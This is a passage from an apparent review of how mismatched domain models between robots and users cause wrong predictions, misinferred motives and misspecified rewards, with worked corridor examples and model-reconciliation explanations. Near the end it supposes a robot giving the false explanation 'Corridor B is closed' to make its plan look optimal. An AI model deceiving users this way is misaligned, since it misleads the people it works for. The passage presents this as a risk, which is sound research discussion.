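*SLOT-V* (2022) had already proposed learning models of what observers expect from data, instead of designing them by hand as earlier researchers had. Pagliarani and colleagues propose combining demonstrations with corrections, an approach they say still needs testing. They call their estimates proxies, which may depend on whom researchers ask, in what situation and how. They want to compare these estimates with how surprised people say they are, how accurately people anticipate the robot, and how often they intervene.

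Such tests are worthwhile because the movement people would choose for a robot isn't always the one they expect from it. A nurse might want the robot to take B but expect it to take A. People may also let a robot continue because they weren't watching, or stop it because its route is inconvenient rather than surprising.

Measured expectations also lack the main advantage of an objective, that it covers new situations. The ten nurses' choices apply to three people in corridor A, and we can infer little from them alone about a new corridor C. Pagliarani and colleagues mention that one could generalise by using inverse reinforcement learning to find an objective that fits the demonstrations. But this would be the objective behind the nurses' choices, which need not match the robot's. The eight nurses who chose B acted as if w were at least 6⅔, while the robot's real value is 5.

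## How a model mismatch makes a true objective mislead

A nurse can know that w is exactly 5, do the sum correctly and still predict the wrong corridor. Suppose corridor B has a fire door. Nurses push through it without slowing down, but the robot has to signal the door's motor and wait, which adds 30 seconds. The robot's total for B is therefore 90, while a nurse who doesn't know about the wait gets 60.

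| People in A | Cost of A | Nurse's prediction (B costs 60) | Robot's choice (B costs 90) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55 | A | A |
| 4 | 60 | Either | A |
| 5 | 65 | B | A |
| 9 | 85 | B | A |
| 10 | 90 | B | Either |
| 11 | 95 | B | B |

The robot switches corridors at ten people, but the nurse expects it to switch at four. Her predictions are wrong whenever there are five to nine people in A. Studying the objective more closely won't help her, because she already understands it correctly.

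"I will take A today" would have been correct on every one of those days. The robot works out its plan with its own domain model, so the announcement already takes the door into account, and the nurse doesn't need to know that the door is slow. (If the robot's own model is wrong, for instance because the door has jammed, its announcements can fail too.)

A nurse who remembers past trips would also do well. Once she has seen the robot take A past nine people and B past eleven, she can expect the same again without knowing why. In the grid tasks of Lage and colleagues and of Narayan, people who reasoned from rewards tended to predict best, but they could see what each action did. Here, a nurse who reasons from the objective does worse than one who relies on memory. When she sees the robot pass nine people, she may conclude that its objective gives people less weight than it does.

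### The kinds of mismatch

To say exactly what the nurse has wrong, we need to list the parts of a domain model. Sreedharan and colleagues write a planning model as ⟨F, A, I, G, C⟩. F is the set of facts that can be true or false, A is the set of actions, I is the set of facts that hold at the start, G is the goal, and C is the cost of each action. Every action has preconditions, which must hold before the robot can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

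G is part of the objective, while C mixes the objective with the domain model. The weight on each second is part of the objective, but the number of seconds an action takes is a fact about the domain, and the fire door changes only that number.

Let Γ(M) be the set of all the single statements that make up a domain model M. The mismatch is then the set of statements that appear in one model and not the other:

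Δ = (Γ(Mᴿ) \ Γ(Mᵁ)) ∪ (Γ(Mᵁ) \ Γ(Mᴿ))

where the backslash means "except those in". If Δ is empty, the robot and the user have the same model. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, also count the discount factor as part of the domain, so a user who expects the robot to be more patient than it is has a mismatch too.

Some mismatches concern the starting facts. A robot's map may still show scaffolding in corridor B that workers took down this morning. A nurse who can see that B is clear will expect the robot to use it, but the robot will avoid it.

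Users can also be wrong about which actions are available to the robot. In one of Mechergui and Sreedharan's simulated worlds, the user doesn't know that the robot can ride a moving walkway, which lets it reach some places easily. A user could also think a robot has an ability it lacks.

People can easily miss constraints on a robot's actions because its body differs from theirs. Sreedharan and colleagues describe Fetch, a mobile robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. Suppose it has to carry a block to another place in as few actions as possible. A user who doesn't know about these constraints expects three actions: pick up the block, move, and put it down. The robot takes four, because it tucks in its arm before moving.

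Fetch's actions can also have effects that people don't expect. Tucking in the arm automatically lowers the torso, so the robot doesn't need to crouch separately. A user who knows that Fetch must be tucked and crouched to drive, but doesn't know that tucking does both, expects five actions.

This example shows that the size of Δ is a poor guide to how well a user will predict the robot's actions. The user who expects three actions is wrong about three things: the two constraints and the extra effect of tucking. A user who learns only that the arm must be tucked is still wrong about two things but correctly predicts all four actions. If that user then learns that the torso must also be low, only one mistake remains, but the prediction is wrong again.

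Differences in concepts are the hardest to describe. In the notation above, F differs between the robot and the user. A robot that learned to navigate from camera images might treat glass doors and freshly polished floors as the same thing and slow down for both. A nurse who thinks in terms of doors and floors has no word for this category, so she has no false belief that a single sentence could correct.

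*Goal Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) groups the differences between users and agents into three broader categories: knowledge of the task, ability to reason, and vocabulary. Knowledge of the task includes starting facts, actions, constraints and effects. A user who shares the robot's knowledge and vocabulary may still fail to plan as far ahead as the robot does.

### How a small error can change the whole action

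One might hope that a nearly correct model would give nearly correct predictions. A basic result in reinforcement learning, the simulation lemma, supports this hope in one respect. It compares the value of the same policy in two models, where value means the expected total reward with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002 to study how programs explore unfamiliar environments. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, give the original version as

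|V − V̂| ≤ ε_R ÷ (1 − γ) + γε_T ÷ 2(1 − γ)²

V and V̂ are the policy's values in the two models, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The models' rewards differ by at most ε_R. The absolute differences between their next-state probabilities, summed over all possible next states, are at most ε_T. If one model moves one percentage point of probability from one outcome to another, ε_T is 0.02.

As the two errors shrink to zero, so does the difference in value. But the effect of errors about what actions do can grow quickly over a long task. With γ = 0.99, the highest possible value is 100. An error of 0.01 in every reward changes the value by at most 1, while an error of one percentage point in the transition probabilities gives a bound of 99, which rules out almost nothing. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws the same contrast. Its bound for transition errors grows with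 the square of the effective horizon, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), so reward errors are mild in comparison.

Lobel and Parr show that the original bound is too pessimistic. It lets the two models drift apart by another percentage point at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track how much probability the models still assign in common, which after t steps is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ. With an error of one percentage point, that is still 37% after 100 steps. Their bound is

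|V − V̂| ≤ 1 ÷ (1 − γ) − (1 − ε_R) ÷ (1 − γ(1 − ε_T/2))

For the same error in the probabilities, this bound is about 50 instead of 99. No better bound is possible, because Lobel and Parr construct a case that reaches it. In one model, the agent stays in a rewarding state forever. In the other, it has a 1% chance at each step of falling into a state where it never earns anything again. With a shorter horizon (γ = 0.9), the same error can change the value by at most 0.83 out of a possible 10.

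In the user's model, the policy the user predicts is at least as good as the one the robot follows. If switching between the user's model and the robot's changes the value of each policy by at most ε, then in the robot's model the predicted policy can be worse than the robot's by at most 2ε. Lobel and Parr use this argument for an agent that plans with an imperfect model, but it applies equally to a person who predicts with one.

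In the fire door example, the nurse has the right cost for corridor A but is off by 30 on the cost of corridor B. The corridor she predicts can therefore be at most 30 worse for the robot than the one it takes. It is 25 worse with five people in A and 5 worse with nine. She predicts the wrong corridor both times, but by this measure her predictions improve as A fills up.

The lemma limits how much value is at stake, but not which action the robot takes. The action is sure to be the same in both models only if the robot's best option beats every other by more than 2ε. When options are close, even a tiny error can change the action. Suppose the nurse thought B took 59 seconds, but it took the robot 61. With four people in A, which then costs 60, she would predict B and the robot would take A. The robot's choice lowers its total cost by only 1, but a nurse waiting at the far end of B would not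 see the robot.

The bound is also useful only if the user's reward is close to the robot's, and a user who inferred the reward by watching the robot can't be sure of that. A reward that fits the robot's behaviour in one environment may be badly wrong in another. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that, for a wide class of assumptions about how behaviour reflects rewards, this can happen even if the two environments are almost identical or only the discount factor changes slightly. However, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give conditions under which a reward learned from a single expert still works after small changes.

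### When users set the objective themselves

So far the manufacturer has chosen the objective and the nurse has tried to predict the robot's behaviour from it. Many users will instead choose an objective to get the behaviour they want, so they have to predict what the robot will do with each candidate. A model mismatch then leads them to choose badly.

Mechergui and Sreedharan describe this process in *Expectation Alignment*. They assume that people start with expectations about what should happen, then look for a reward function to bring it about. An expectation consists of a set of states, a sign such as = or >, and a number, which together restrict how often the robot visits those states, with later visits counting for less. For example, "never enter the operating theatre" requires a frequency of 0 for that room, and "go to the ward" requires a frequency above 0 for the ward.

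Users could in theory list all their expectations, but the list may be very long, and people tend to leave out things they think can't happen, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

A reward function is "human-sufficient" if every policy the user thinks the robot might choose would meet all the expectations in the user's model. It is "misspecified" if at least one policy optimal in the robot's domain would break an expectation in that domain. A reward can be both because the user may have the domain wrong, misjudge how the robot plans, or misjudge whether a policy meets the expectations, especially where probabilities are involved.

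Suppose a ward manager wants the robot to use corridor A when there are up to four people in it and corridor B when there are five or more. She can set only w, and she doesn't know about the fire door. She needs 40 + 4w < 60 and 40 + 5w > 60, so w must be between 4 and 5, and she chooses 4.5. Because of the door, the robot keeps using A until there are more than 11 people in it. Her choice is human-sufficient and misspecified.

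No value of w both looks right to the manager and makes the robot do what she wants. The robot would need a w between 10 and 12.5, but if a technician suggested 11, she would object. By her calculation, A's total would then be 62 with only two people in it, so the robot would avoid a nearly empty corridor.

Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that this can happen even when the user is free to choose any reward for each action in each state. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches, after which it cannot act again. The right switch takes it to a safe end state and the left switch to an unsafe one. The supervisor wants the robot to reach the safe state and avoid the unsafe one, but mistakenly believes that the left switch leads to the safe state and the right switch to the unsafe one.

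Since the robot acts only once, only the reward for pressing each switch matters. If the left switch has the higher reward, the supervisor approves, but pressing it puts the robot in the unsafe state. If the right switch has the higher reward, the robot ends up safe, but the supervisor expects it to end up in the unsafe state and rejects the reward. If the rewards are equal, both switches are optimal. A supervisor might trust the robot to press the left one, but that leads to the unsafe state. No reward function passes both tests, although the robot could easily do what the supervisor wants.

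Many researchers treat the reward a person specifies as an imperfect clue to a "true" reward the person has in mind. Inverse reward design, a method from 2017, tries to infer this true reward so that the robot can use it in new environments. Mechergui and Sreedharan reply that the supervisor's reward is already the true one for the supervisor, because it produces exactly the right behaviour in the supervisor's model. A robot that recovered it perfectly would still press the wrong switch. They argue that a robot should look for the expectations behind a reward, since these carry over from one domain to the other.

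### How far the two-switch result reaches

The proof depends on the supervisor being able to reward pressing a switch but not being in the safe state, because the robot takes no action there. If the supervisor could give a point for arriving in the safe state, that reward would look right in the supervisor's model and lead the robot to safety in its own, regardless of which switch leads there in each model. Mechergui and Sreedharan's own simulations attach rewards to states, so the two-switch problem would not arise in them in this form.

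For simple tasks, this solution works in general. Suppose there are finitely many states, and the robot must reach one end state without ever entering another. If the task is possible in both the user's model and the robot's, a reward for the first state and a large enough penalty for the second will produce the right behaviour in both models.

Rewarding states doesn't always help, however. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which it causes the problem. An agent's task is to take action a in state 1 and action b in state 2. In one environment, a keeps the agent where it is and b moves it to the other state, so an agent that does the task ends up staying in state 1. In another environment, the effects of the two actions are swapped, so the agent ends up staying in state 2. A reward for being in a state has to favour state 1 in the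 first environment and state 2 in the second, so no single state reward works in both.

Here, rewarding actions would solve the problem. Abel and colleagues suspected that similar cases exist for rewards that depend on actions, and the two switches are one. In both examples, the reward cannot depend directly on what the task is about. The supervisor cares about an outcome but can reward only actions, while Abel and colleagues' task consists of actions but the reward can depend only on states.

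Experiments also suggest that learned rewards carry over better to a changed domain when they depend only on outcomes. In *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), programs learned a reward from demonstrations in a small maze, then used it after the walls had moved. Only the method that learned a reward for states alone consistently reached the goal. Rewards that also depended on actions encouraged the old path, which was now blocked.

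A reward of this kind can be "disentangled", which *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines as having the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities considered. This makes the reward safe to move to a new environment. But a user whose model is wrong can still mispredict the robot, because even the true reward leads to different predictions in different models.

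The ward manager could also avoid her problem by rewarding outcomes directly. She could penalise the robot for entering A when five or more people are there, and for entering B when fewer than five people are in A. This would work with or without the fire door, but she would lose the advantage of having an objective, because the robot would go through B to avoid five people in A even if the trip took an hour.

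So the theorem is consistent with a single reward being true for two different domains, and for a plain goal there often is one. The difficulty is more serious for trade-offs, because the weight that produces the behaviour a user wants depends on the options the robot has. For example, the manager's weight of 4.5 for avoiding a person is sensible only if the detour takes 20 seconds.

### Goals that leave out what seems obvious

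Mechergui and Sreedharan turned their account into an algorithm that asks users questions. It starts with the reward the user specified and the user's model, which it assumes the robot knows. The user might want the robot to reach the states that every optimal policy in that model visits, and to avoid the states that no optimal policy visits. The robot then looks for a policy in its own domain that meets all of these possible requirements. If it can't find one, it asks about the states that prevent it, for example whether it needs to avoid a certain square.

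The tests used five kinds of grid world, with up to 144 squares and a simulated user who always answered correctly. The algorithm guarantees that the robot breaks no expectations, and the robot asked between 1 and 14 questions on average, depending on the grid. With a simplified version of inverse reward design, the robot asked no questions and broke between 1 and 6 expectations on average. In these tests, the robot using the algorithm knew exactly how the user's model was wrong, which is a lot to assume outside a simulation.

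In *Goal Alignment*, Mechergui and Sreedharan apply the same idea to plain goals. A user asks a household robot for a cup of tea and suggests a plan: fetch a ladder, climb it, take the good tea leaves and make the tea. The robot can't climb ladders. If it considered only the stated goal, it would use the nearest leaves, the poor ones at the bottom of the cupboard. Mechergui and Sreedharan call a stated goal misaligned when the robot has a plan that achieves it without achieving everything the user wants.

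The suggested plan is useless as instructions, but it contains information about the full goal. The robot works out what the plan would result in under the user's model. There would be tea, made with good leaves, and the robot would have used the ladder. The user's real goal must consist of some or all of these outcomes. If the robot can achieve all of them by other means, it needs no further information. Otherwise it asks about individual outcomes, such as whether using the ladder matters. In 13 of 25 standard planning problems, again with simulated users, the robot didn't need to ask any questions.

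Asking "Is that everything you want?" would not work. Mechergui and Sreedharan point out that no one would think to request tea made with water, because people can't imagine making it any other way. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues build on this observation in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (2025) by looking for "bottlenecks", states that the robot would have to pass through on every route to the goal if the user's model were correct. Users have no reason to mention these states, even if they care about them.

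The paper's example is a tourist who asks an AI guide for a plan to get to a famous art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro, and expects to cross the river and walk through the centre on the way. The guide plans a metro journey, which fulfils the request but skips the sights. If the guide only repeated its objective, "get to the art museum", the tourist would agree and still expect the walk. Telling the tourist the plan, "We will take the metro", would reveal the misunderstanding at once.

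## How users misread a robot's motives when their model is wrong

The manufacturer has told the nurses that w is 5. One nurse, who doesn't know about the slow fire door, sees the robot take corridor A past six people. She thinks the penalty for corridor B is 60, so the penalty for A, 40 + 6w, can be at most 60, and w at most 3.3. She decides that the manufacturer's figure is false and that the robot gives people less weight than it should. But the penalty for B is actually 90 because of the door, so the trip shows only that w is at most 8.3, which is consistent with 5.

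Watching the robot for longer makes her more confident in the wrong answer. It takes A past nine people and B when there are eleven in A, so she puts w between 1.8 and 2.2. If she sees it go either way with ten people in A, she settles on exactly 2. This value fits every trip the robot has made in these two corridors, and every trip it will make. If d is the hidden delay in seconds, the robot switches corridors when the number of people in A reaches

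(20 + d) ÷ w

This is 10 for w = 5 with a 30-second delay, and also for w = 2 with no delay.

The mistake matters when the hospital opens corridor C, which is empty, has no fire door and takes 50 seconds. With four people in A, the nurse expects the robot to take A because she thinks its cost is 48. The robot's cost for A is 60, so it takes C. Only this choice gives her evidence against w = 2, because it implies that w is at least 2.5.

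She could also have reasoned in the other direction. If w is 5, the robot's trip past six people totals 70, so B must total at least 70, ten more than she thought. She would have inferred a delay without going near the door. A true objective can help people correct their model of the domain, but only if they trust the objective more than the model.

Suppose she was 90% sure of the manufacturer's figure and otherwise thought that w was 2. Independently of this, she saw a 5% chance that something delays the robot by 30 seconds in B. The trip past six people rules out one of the four combinations, and Bayes' rule rescales the rest:

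| w | Delay in B | Probability before the trip | Probability after the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | None | 85.5% | 0% |
| 5 | 30 seconds | 4.5% | 31% |
| 2 | None | 9.5% | 66% |
| 2 | 30 seconds | 0.5% | 3% |

She now thinks the figure is 69% likely to be false. If she had given the delay a 20% chance, she would have put that likelihood at 36%. If she had never considered a delay, she would be certain that the figure was false.

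### Judging beliefs and desires together

People can weigh beliefs and desires in this way when they watch each other. In *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017), 16 people watched animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one, the student can see a Korean truck from his office, but he walks past it to look behind a building. He finds a Lebanese truck there and goes back to the Korean one. The participants judged that he most wanted Mexican food and had wrongly believed that the Mexican truck was behind the building, although no Mexican truck appears in the animation.

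The researchers' model of these judgements treats the student as someone who plans sensibly given what he believes, and applies Bayes' rule to both unknowns at once:

P(beliefs, desires | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

(The full version also works out what the student can see from each spot.) They compared it with three simpler models across 73 animations. The table shows how closely each model's answers correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 is a perfect match:

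| Model | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs and desires together | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| The student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| Walking costs the student nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Rules of thumb about the direction of movement | 0.62 | 0.77 |

The second model assumes that the agent plans with the facts as the observer knows them, which is the nurse's mistake. It cannot represent a false belief, and it matches people's judgements about desires less well.

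In another experiment, Baker and colleagues told participants which of three food carts the student preferred, but hid the carts. Participants had to infer each cart's location from the student's path, and the full model again matched their answers closely (0.91). The nurse who trusts the manufacturer's figure makes the same kind of inference when she concludes that B must be slow.

These tasks were easier than the nurse's in one important way, because the researchers asked directly about the student's beliefs and listed the possibilities (a Lebanese truck, a Mexican truck or an empty space). The nurse would have to think of a fire door without being given a list.

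### Why behaviour alone can't settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied the problem in its most general form. They split an agent into a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into behaviour and includes any biases and false beliefs. They assume an observer who knows exactly what the agent does in every situation and wants to infer both the reward function and the planner.

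Users cannot infer a robot's reward function from its behaviour without further assumptions. Any reward function fits any behaviour, because some planner would produce that behaviour regardless of the reward. The hospital robot might have no preferences and follow a fixed list of choices. It might want, at each moment, to do exactly what it does. Or it might like long trips and crowds but always pick the option it likes least.

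Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out these far-fetched ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. By this measure the fixed list is very simple, since it contains little beyond the behaviour itself. The robot that likes crowds and picks the worst option is about as simple as the real one, because its description needs only two extra minus signs. They also argue, though they can't prove it, that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to record the agent's particular biases.

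Watching the agent in many environments may not help either, because that narrows down the reward only if the observer knows how the agent plans.

Yet people often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation, and call these "normative assumptions". In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a strong hand, although Bob is playing very confidently. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he will beat her. The two rewards are exact opposites, yet lead to the same call. Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure might see whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, if the procedure's labels mean what they appear to mean.

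The problem is less hopeless for a robot, because its engineers know how it plans. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, point out that the impossibility proof depends on being free to choose any planning process. If we know the process, we can no longer pair any reward with any behaviour, though they accept that more than one answer remains. A nurse who knows that the robot always takes the route that best meets its objective can rule out that it likes crowds, but she still can't tell w = 5 with a delay from w = 2 without one.

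Stronger assumptions can narrow the possibilities further. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, simulated an animal that travels between two boxes in which food appears and disappears. The animal was wrong about how often this happened and how reliable the boxes' coloured signals were. The researchers assumed that it acted rationally and understood the structure of the task, though not the exact numbers. From its actions and what it could observe, they recovered its mistaken numbers and the penalties it attached to travelling and opening a box. Similarly, a nurse would have a better chance of inferring a delay if she already knew that B had a door and only had to estimate the wait.

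### When a machine misreads a person

Most research on this error studies the reverse case, in which a machine tries to work out what a person wants. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) consider people who control a machine badly because they are wrong about what their actions do. An ordinary inverse reinforcement learning program assumes that people know the effects of their actions, so it infers goals they don't have.

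Their solution has two stages. In the first, people perform tasks whose goals the program knows. It assumes that a person in state s is more likely to choose an action a the more valuable it seems:

P(a | s) ∝ e^(Q(s,a))

where Q(s,a) = the average of R(s,a,s′) + γV(s′) over the next states s′ that the person expects.

V is the value of continuing from s′, and γ is the discount factor. Since the program is given R, it can search for the expectations about s′ that make the person's actions most likely. In the second stage, it holds these expectations fixed and uses them to infer what the person wants in a new task.

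One known task is not enough for the program to infer what a player believes each key does. If the player is only ever trying to reach one spot, the program can explain any key press by supposing the player thinks every key leads there. With several goals, the same beliefs have to explain all the player's actions. The program can also start by assuming that the player's beliefs are fairly close to the truth.

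Reddy and colleagues first tested this on a simulated user whose controls were scrambled, so that pressing "left" might cause a move down. The two-stage method learned the user's rewards where the standard method failed, and it did much better than one that tried to learn rewards and beliefs at the same time.

They then asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, across nine landing sites. Without help they crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The program found that their actions made more sense for a slower version of the game. To help, it worked out where a player expected each key press to lead, then fired whichever thruster would actually take the craft there.

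With this help, people landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for both). Their average agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7. Agreement with "My actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not significant. This makes sense because the program was replacing their actions to carry out their intentions.

The experiment with people tested only whether the program could infer where a player wanted to go next. It inferred whole reward functions only in the simulation. Players also may not have believed that the game was slower than it was. Someone with slow reactions might play in much the same way, and Reddy and colleagues note that people who know the real physics may still plan with a simpler version of it.

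Gong and Zhang tried to infer people's preferences and beliefs together, without using tasks whose goals were known. Their program learns from ratings of a robot's behaviour. They assume that people imagine what the robot should do, given what they want and what they think it can do, and rate its behaviour higher the closer it comes to this.

In one experiment, a robot fetched coffee, sometimes in the rain. An umbrella kept it dry but could make it spill the coffee. Some participants saw a humanoid robot and others a robot on wheels. After the researchers removed invalid responses, 12 people remained in each group. The researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill than the wheeled robot, but participants expected it to spill more (3.58 compared with 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also said they cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 compared with 2.83).

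From the ratings, the program correctly inferred that people cared more about keeping the humanoid dry. A version that assumed people's beliefs were correct inferred the opposite. This is only modest evidence, because there were so few participants and the p-values for the differences in what they said were 0.047 and 0.027. But it shows how a false belief about a robot can reverse the preference a learner infers, as well as blur it.

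Two recent studies provide better evidence that people's beliefs affect their feedback. In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning* (Shaheen, West and Zhang, 2026), 211 people, mostly students, helped plan an elf's route to a cookie across a grid full of holes. They were randomly assigned to read either that the ground was stable or that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. The goal was always the same, and participants never saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't learn from the result.

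The instructions changed how risky people thought it was to walk along an edge, and this changed their feedback whether they chose between two routes, dragged a route to a better position, or placed obstacles to make the elf plan again. Shaheen and colleagues warn that if people avoid a safe shortcut because they think it is dangerous, a machine may learn that they like long routes.

People's feedback also depends on how capable they think the machine is. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. Someone who expects the car to drive perfectly will prefer the short road, while someone who expects mistakes will prefer the long one, even if both care equally about time and safety. In their study, simple prompts about an agent's capabilities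 significantly changed people's preferences.

Some false beliefs do little damage. In the simulations of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022), small differences in behaviour led to small errors in the inferred reward. The amount a false belief changed the person's behaviour predicted the error better than how false the belief was. Similarly, a nurse could misjudge by a minute how long it takes to travel down a corridor and still judge the robot's motives correctly, if the corridor is so long that the robot would never use it.

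### "Cannot" and "does not want to"

Users who overestimate a robot's abilities may think it doesn't want to do something when it can't. Gong and Zhang describe a robot vacuum cleaner that loses its grip on hardwood floors and may get stuck there, so it cleans every room except the living room. An owner who doesn't know about the problem may think it is doing a poor job and give it a low rating. Conversely, if the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it, an owner who thinks it was designed to clean one room at a time may be quite satisfied.

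Users may still misread a robot's motives after watching it fail. A robot arm that reaches for a shelf, stops and draws back may have found the shelf too heavy to push, or it may only have been checking where the shelf was. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) designed movements that show both what a robot is trying to do and why it can't.

Their program keeps the robot's hand at the point where it can go no further and looks for a smooth movement in which the elbow, shoulder and base copy the motion the hand would have made if the task had been possible. A robot that can't lift a cup keeps hold of it and raises its elbow. One that can't push a shelf moves its body towards the shelf while its hand stays still. Copying how the elbow and shoulder themselves would move in a successful attempt worked less well. For the shelf, it made the robot swing to one side.

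In preliminary studies, people found the movement clearest when the robot made the attempt quickly, returned more slowly and repeated the sequence three times. In the main study, 120 participants watched videos of a simulated robot failing at one of five tasks. Half saw the new movements, and the rest saw the robot repeatedly draw back and reach out again. All participants then ranked four possible goals. For a robot trying to push a box, for example, the wrong options were sensing, stroking or knocking on the box.

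Of the people who saw the new movements, 95% chose the right goal, compared with 60% of those who saw the repeated failures. The improvement was largest for the two pushing tasks. When the robot reached for a cup, most people could guess that its goal was to lift the cup, even from the repeated failures.

People found the cause harder to identify. Among five explanations, they ranked the correct one, that the cup was too heavy, about second on average with the new movements and third without them. The other explanations were that the robot had broken down, didn't know how to do the task, was waiting for permission or wasn't strong enough. The last is nearly the same as the correct one, and Kwon and colleagues didn't expect the movements to distinguish the two.

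The method works only when the robot can't move its hand any further. It can't show that a robot is unable to grasp or see something, and it wouldn't help with the fire door. The robot can get through the door, but it has good reason to take corridor A and avoid the wait. It seldom goes near the door, so the nurses who wonder why it keeps pushing past people in the corridor have little chance of seeing it wait.

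## Repairing the mismatch: explaining differences, meeting expectations or changing the surroundings

The robot can tell the nurses about the fire door: "The door in corridor B delays me by 30 seconds." A nurse who hears this and knows that w is 5 will predict the right corridor for any number of people in A (except ten, when the costs are equal). Once she includes the delay, the robot's past trips imply that w is between 4.5 and 5.6 instead of near 2, so she no longer has reason to doubt the manufacturer's figure.

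The robot could instead take corridor B whenever the nurses expect it to, or the hospital could do something about the door.

### Finding the fewest facts that explain a plan

A robot's domain model may contain thousands of facts, so the robot needs a way to pick out the one about the door. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats this as a search problem. Earlier planning programs mostly justified their plans using their own models, which convinces only listeners who share those models.

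Let C(π, M) be the cost of plan π in model M, and C\*(M) the lowest cost of any plan that reaches the goal in M. The robot's plan is optimal in its own model, so C(π, Mᴿ) = C\*(Mᴿ). It needs explaining if it is not optimal in the user's model, which means C(π, Mᵁ) > C\*(Mᵁ). For example, with six people in A, the nurse thinks the robot's plan costs 70 and B would cost 60.

An explanation E is a set of corrections. Each one adds a true statement to the user's model or removes a false one. The explanation is complete if the robot's plan is optimal in the corrected model:

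C(π, Mᵁ + E) = C\*(Mᵁ + E)

Suppose the nurse is wrong about three things. She doesn't know about the door, she doesn't know that the robot needs five seconds to leave its charging dock before every trip, and she thinks it can carry two trays when it can carry only one. The program starts with her model and tries one correction at a time:

| Correction | Cost of A | Cost of B | Is A optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
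| None | 70 | 60 | No |
| Leaving the dock takes five seconds | 75 | 65 | No |
| The robot can carry only one tray | 70 | 60 | No |
| The door delays the robot by 30 seconds | 70 | 90 | Yes |

The correction about the door is enough on its own, so the program stops. If no single correction had worked, it would have tried pairs and then all three. Because it tries small sets first, it finds the shortest complete explanation, which Chakraborti and colleagues call minimally complete. To save time, it starts with corrections that concern the robot's plan or the plan the user expects.

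Every correction has to agree with the robot's own model. Without this rule, the robot could give the false explanation "Corridor B is closed", which is just as short and easier to remember. The nurse would then correctly predict that the robot would take corridor A, until there were eleven people in it. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that dropping the rule would allow a robot to deceive people, and that even white lies would raise ethical concerns.

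### Explanations that survive further learning

A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. For Fetch, the robot that tucks in its arm before it drives, the minimal explanation is that the arm must be tucked. That explanation no longer justifies the plan once the user learns that the torso must also be low.

A monotonic explanation stays complete no matter which other facts from the robot's model the user learns later. For Fetch, the shortest one has two facts: the torso must be low, and tucking in the arm lowers it. To find one, the program starts from the robot's model and removes as many facts as it can while the plan stays optimal in every model along the way. The facts it can't remove make up the explanation.

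The robot could also skip the search and send every difference between the two models. This explanation is complete and monotonic, but it may be very long. Another shortcut is to send only the differences that concern actions in the robot's plan. In the hospital, the robot would then tell the nurse only facts about corridor A and leave out the door in B.

Chakraborti and colleagues tested their programs on standard planning problems after deleting random facts from the user's model. In two of the three domains, the user's model lacked ten facts. Minimal explanations needed one to three of them, and monotonic explanations needed one to five. In the third domain, both kinds needed four or five of the five missing facts. The search for an explanation also slows as the number of differences grows. For one problem with toy blocks, it took 18 seconds with three differences and nearly two hours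 with ten.

Even a monotonic explanation may not help the user predict the robot. After hearing the two facts about Fetch, a user could just as well expect it to lower its torso without tucking in its arm, because that plan also has four actions. The explanation only makes the robot's plan tied for best in the user's model.

It may also fail to cover the next trip. Suppose the robot's 30-second delay is 10 seconds signalling the door's motor and 20 seconds waiting for the door to open. The signalling alone raises B's total from 60 to 70, the same as A's with six people in it. "I need 10 seconds to signal the door" is therefore a complete explanation for taking A. It is also monotonic, because learning about the wait only makes B look worse. But when there are seven people in A the next day, the nurse puts A at 75 and B at 70 and predicts B, while the robot takes A.

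### What people explained and accepted

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018), an empirical follow-up with the same main title, tested these ideas on people. It used an imaginary search-and-rescue mission in which a robot explores a damaged building while a human commander waits outside with a map from before the disaster. Rubble has since blocked some passages, and collapsed walls have opened others.

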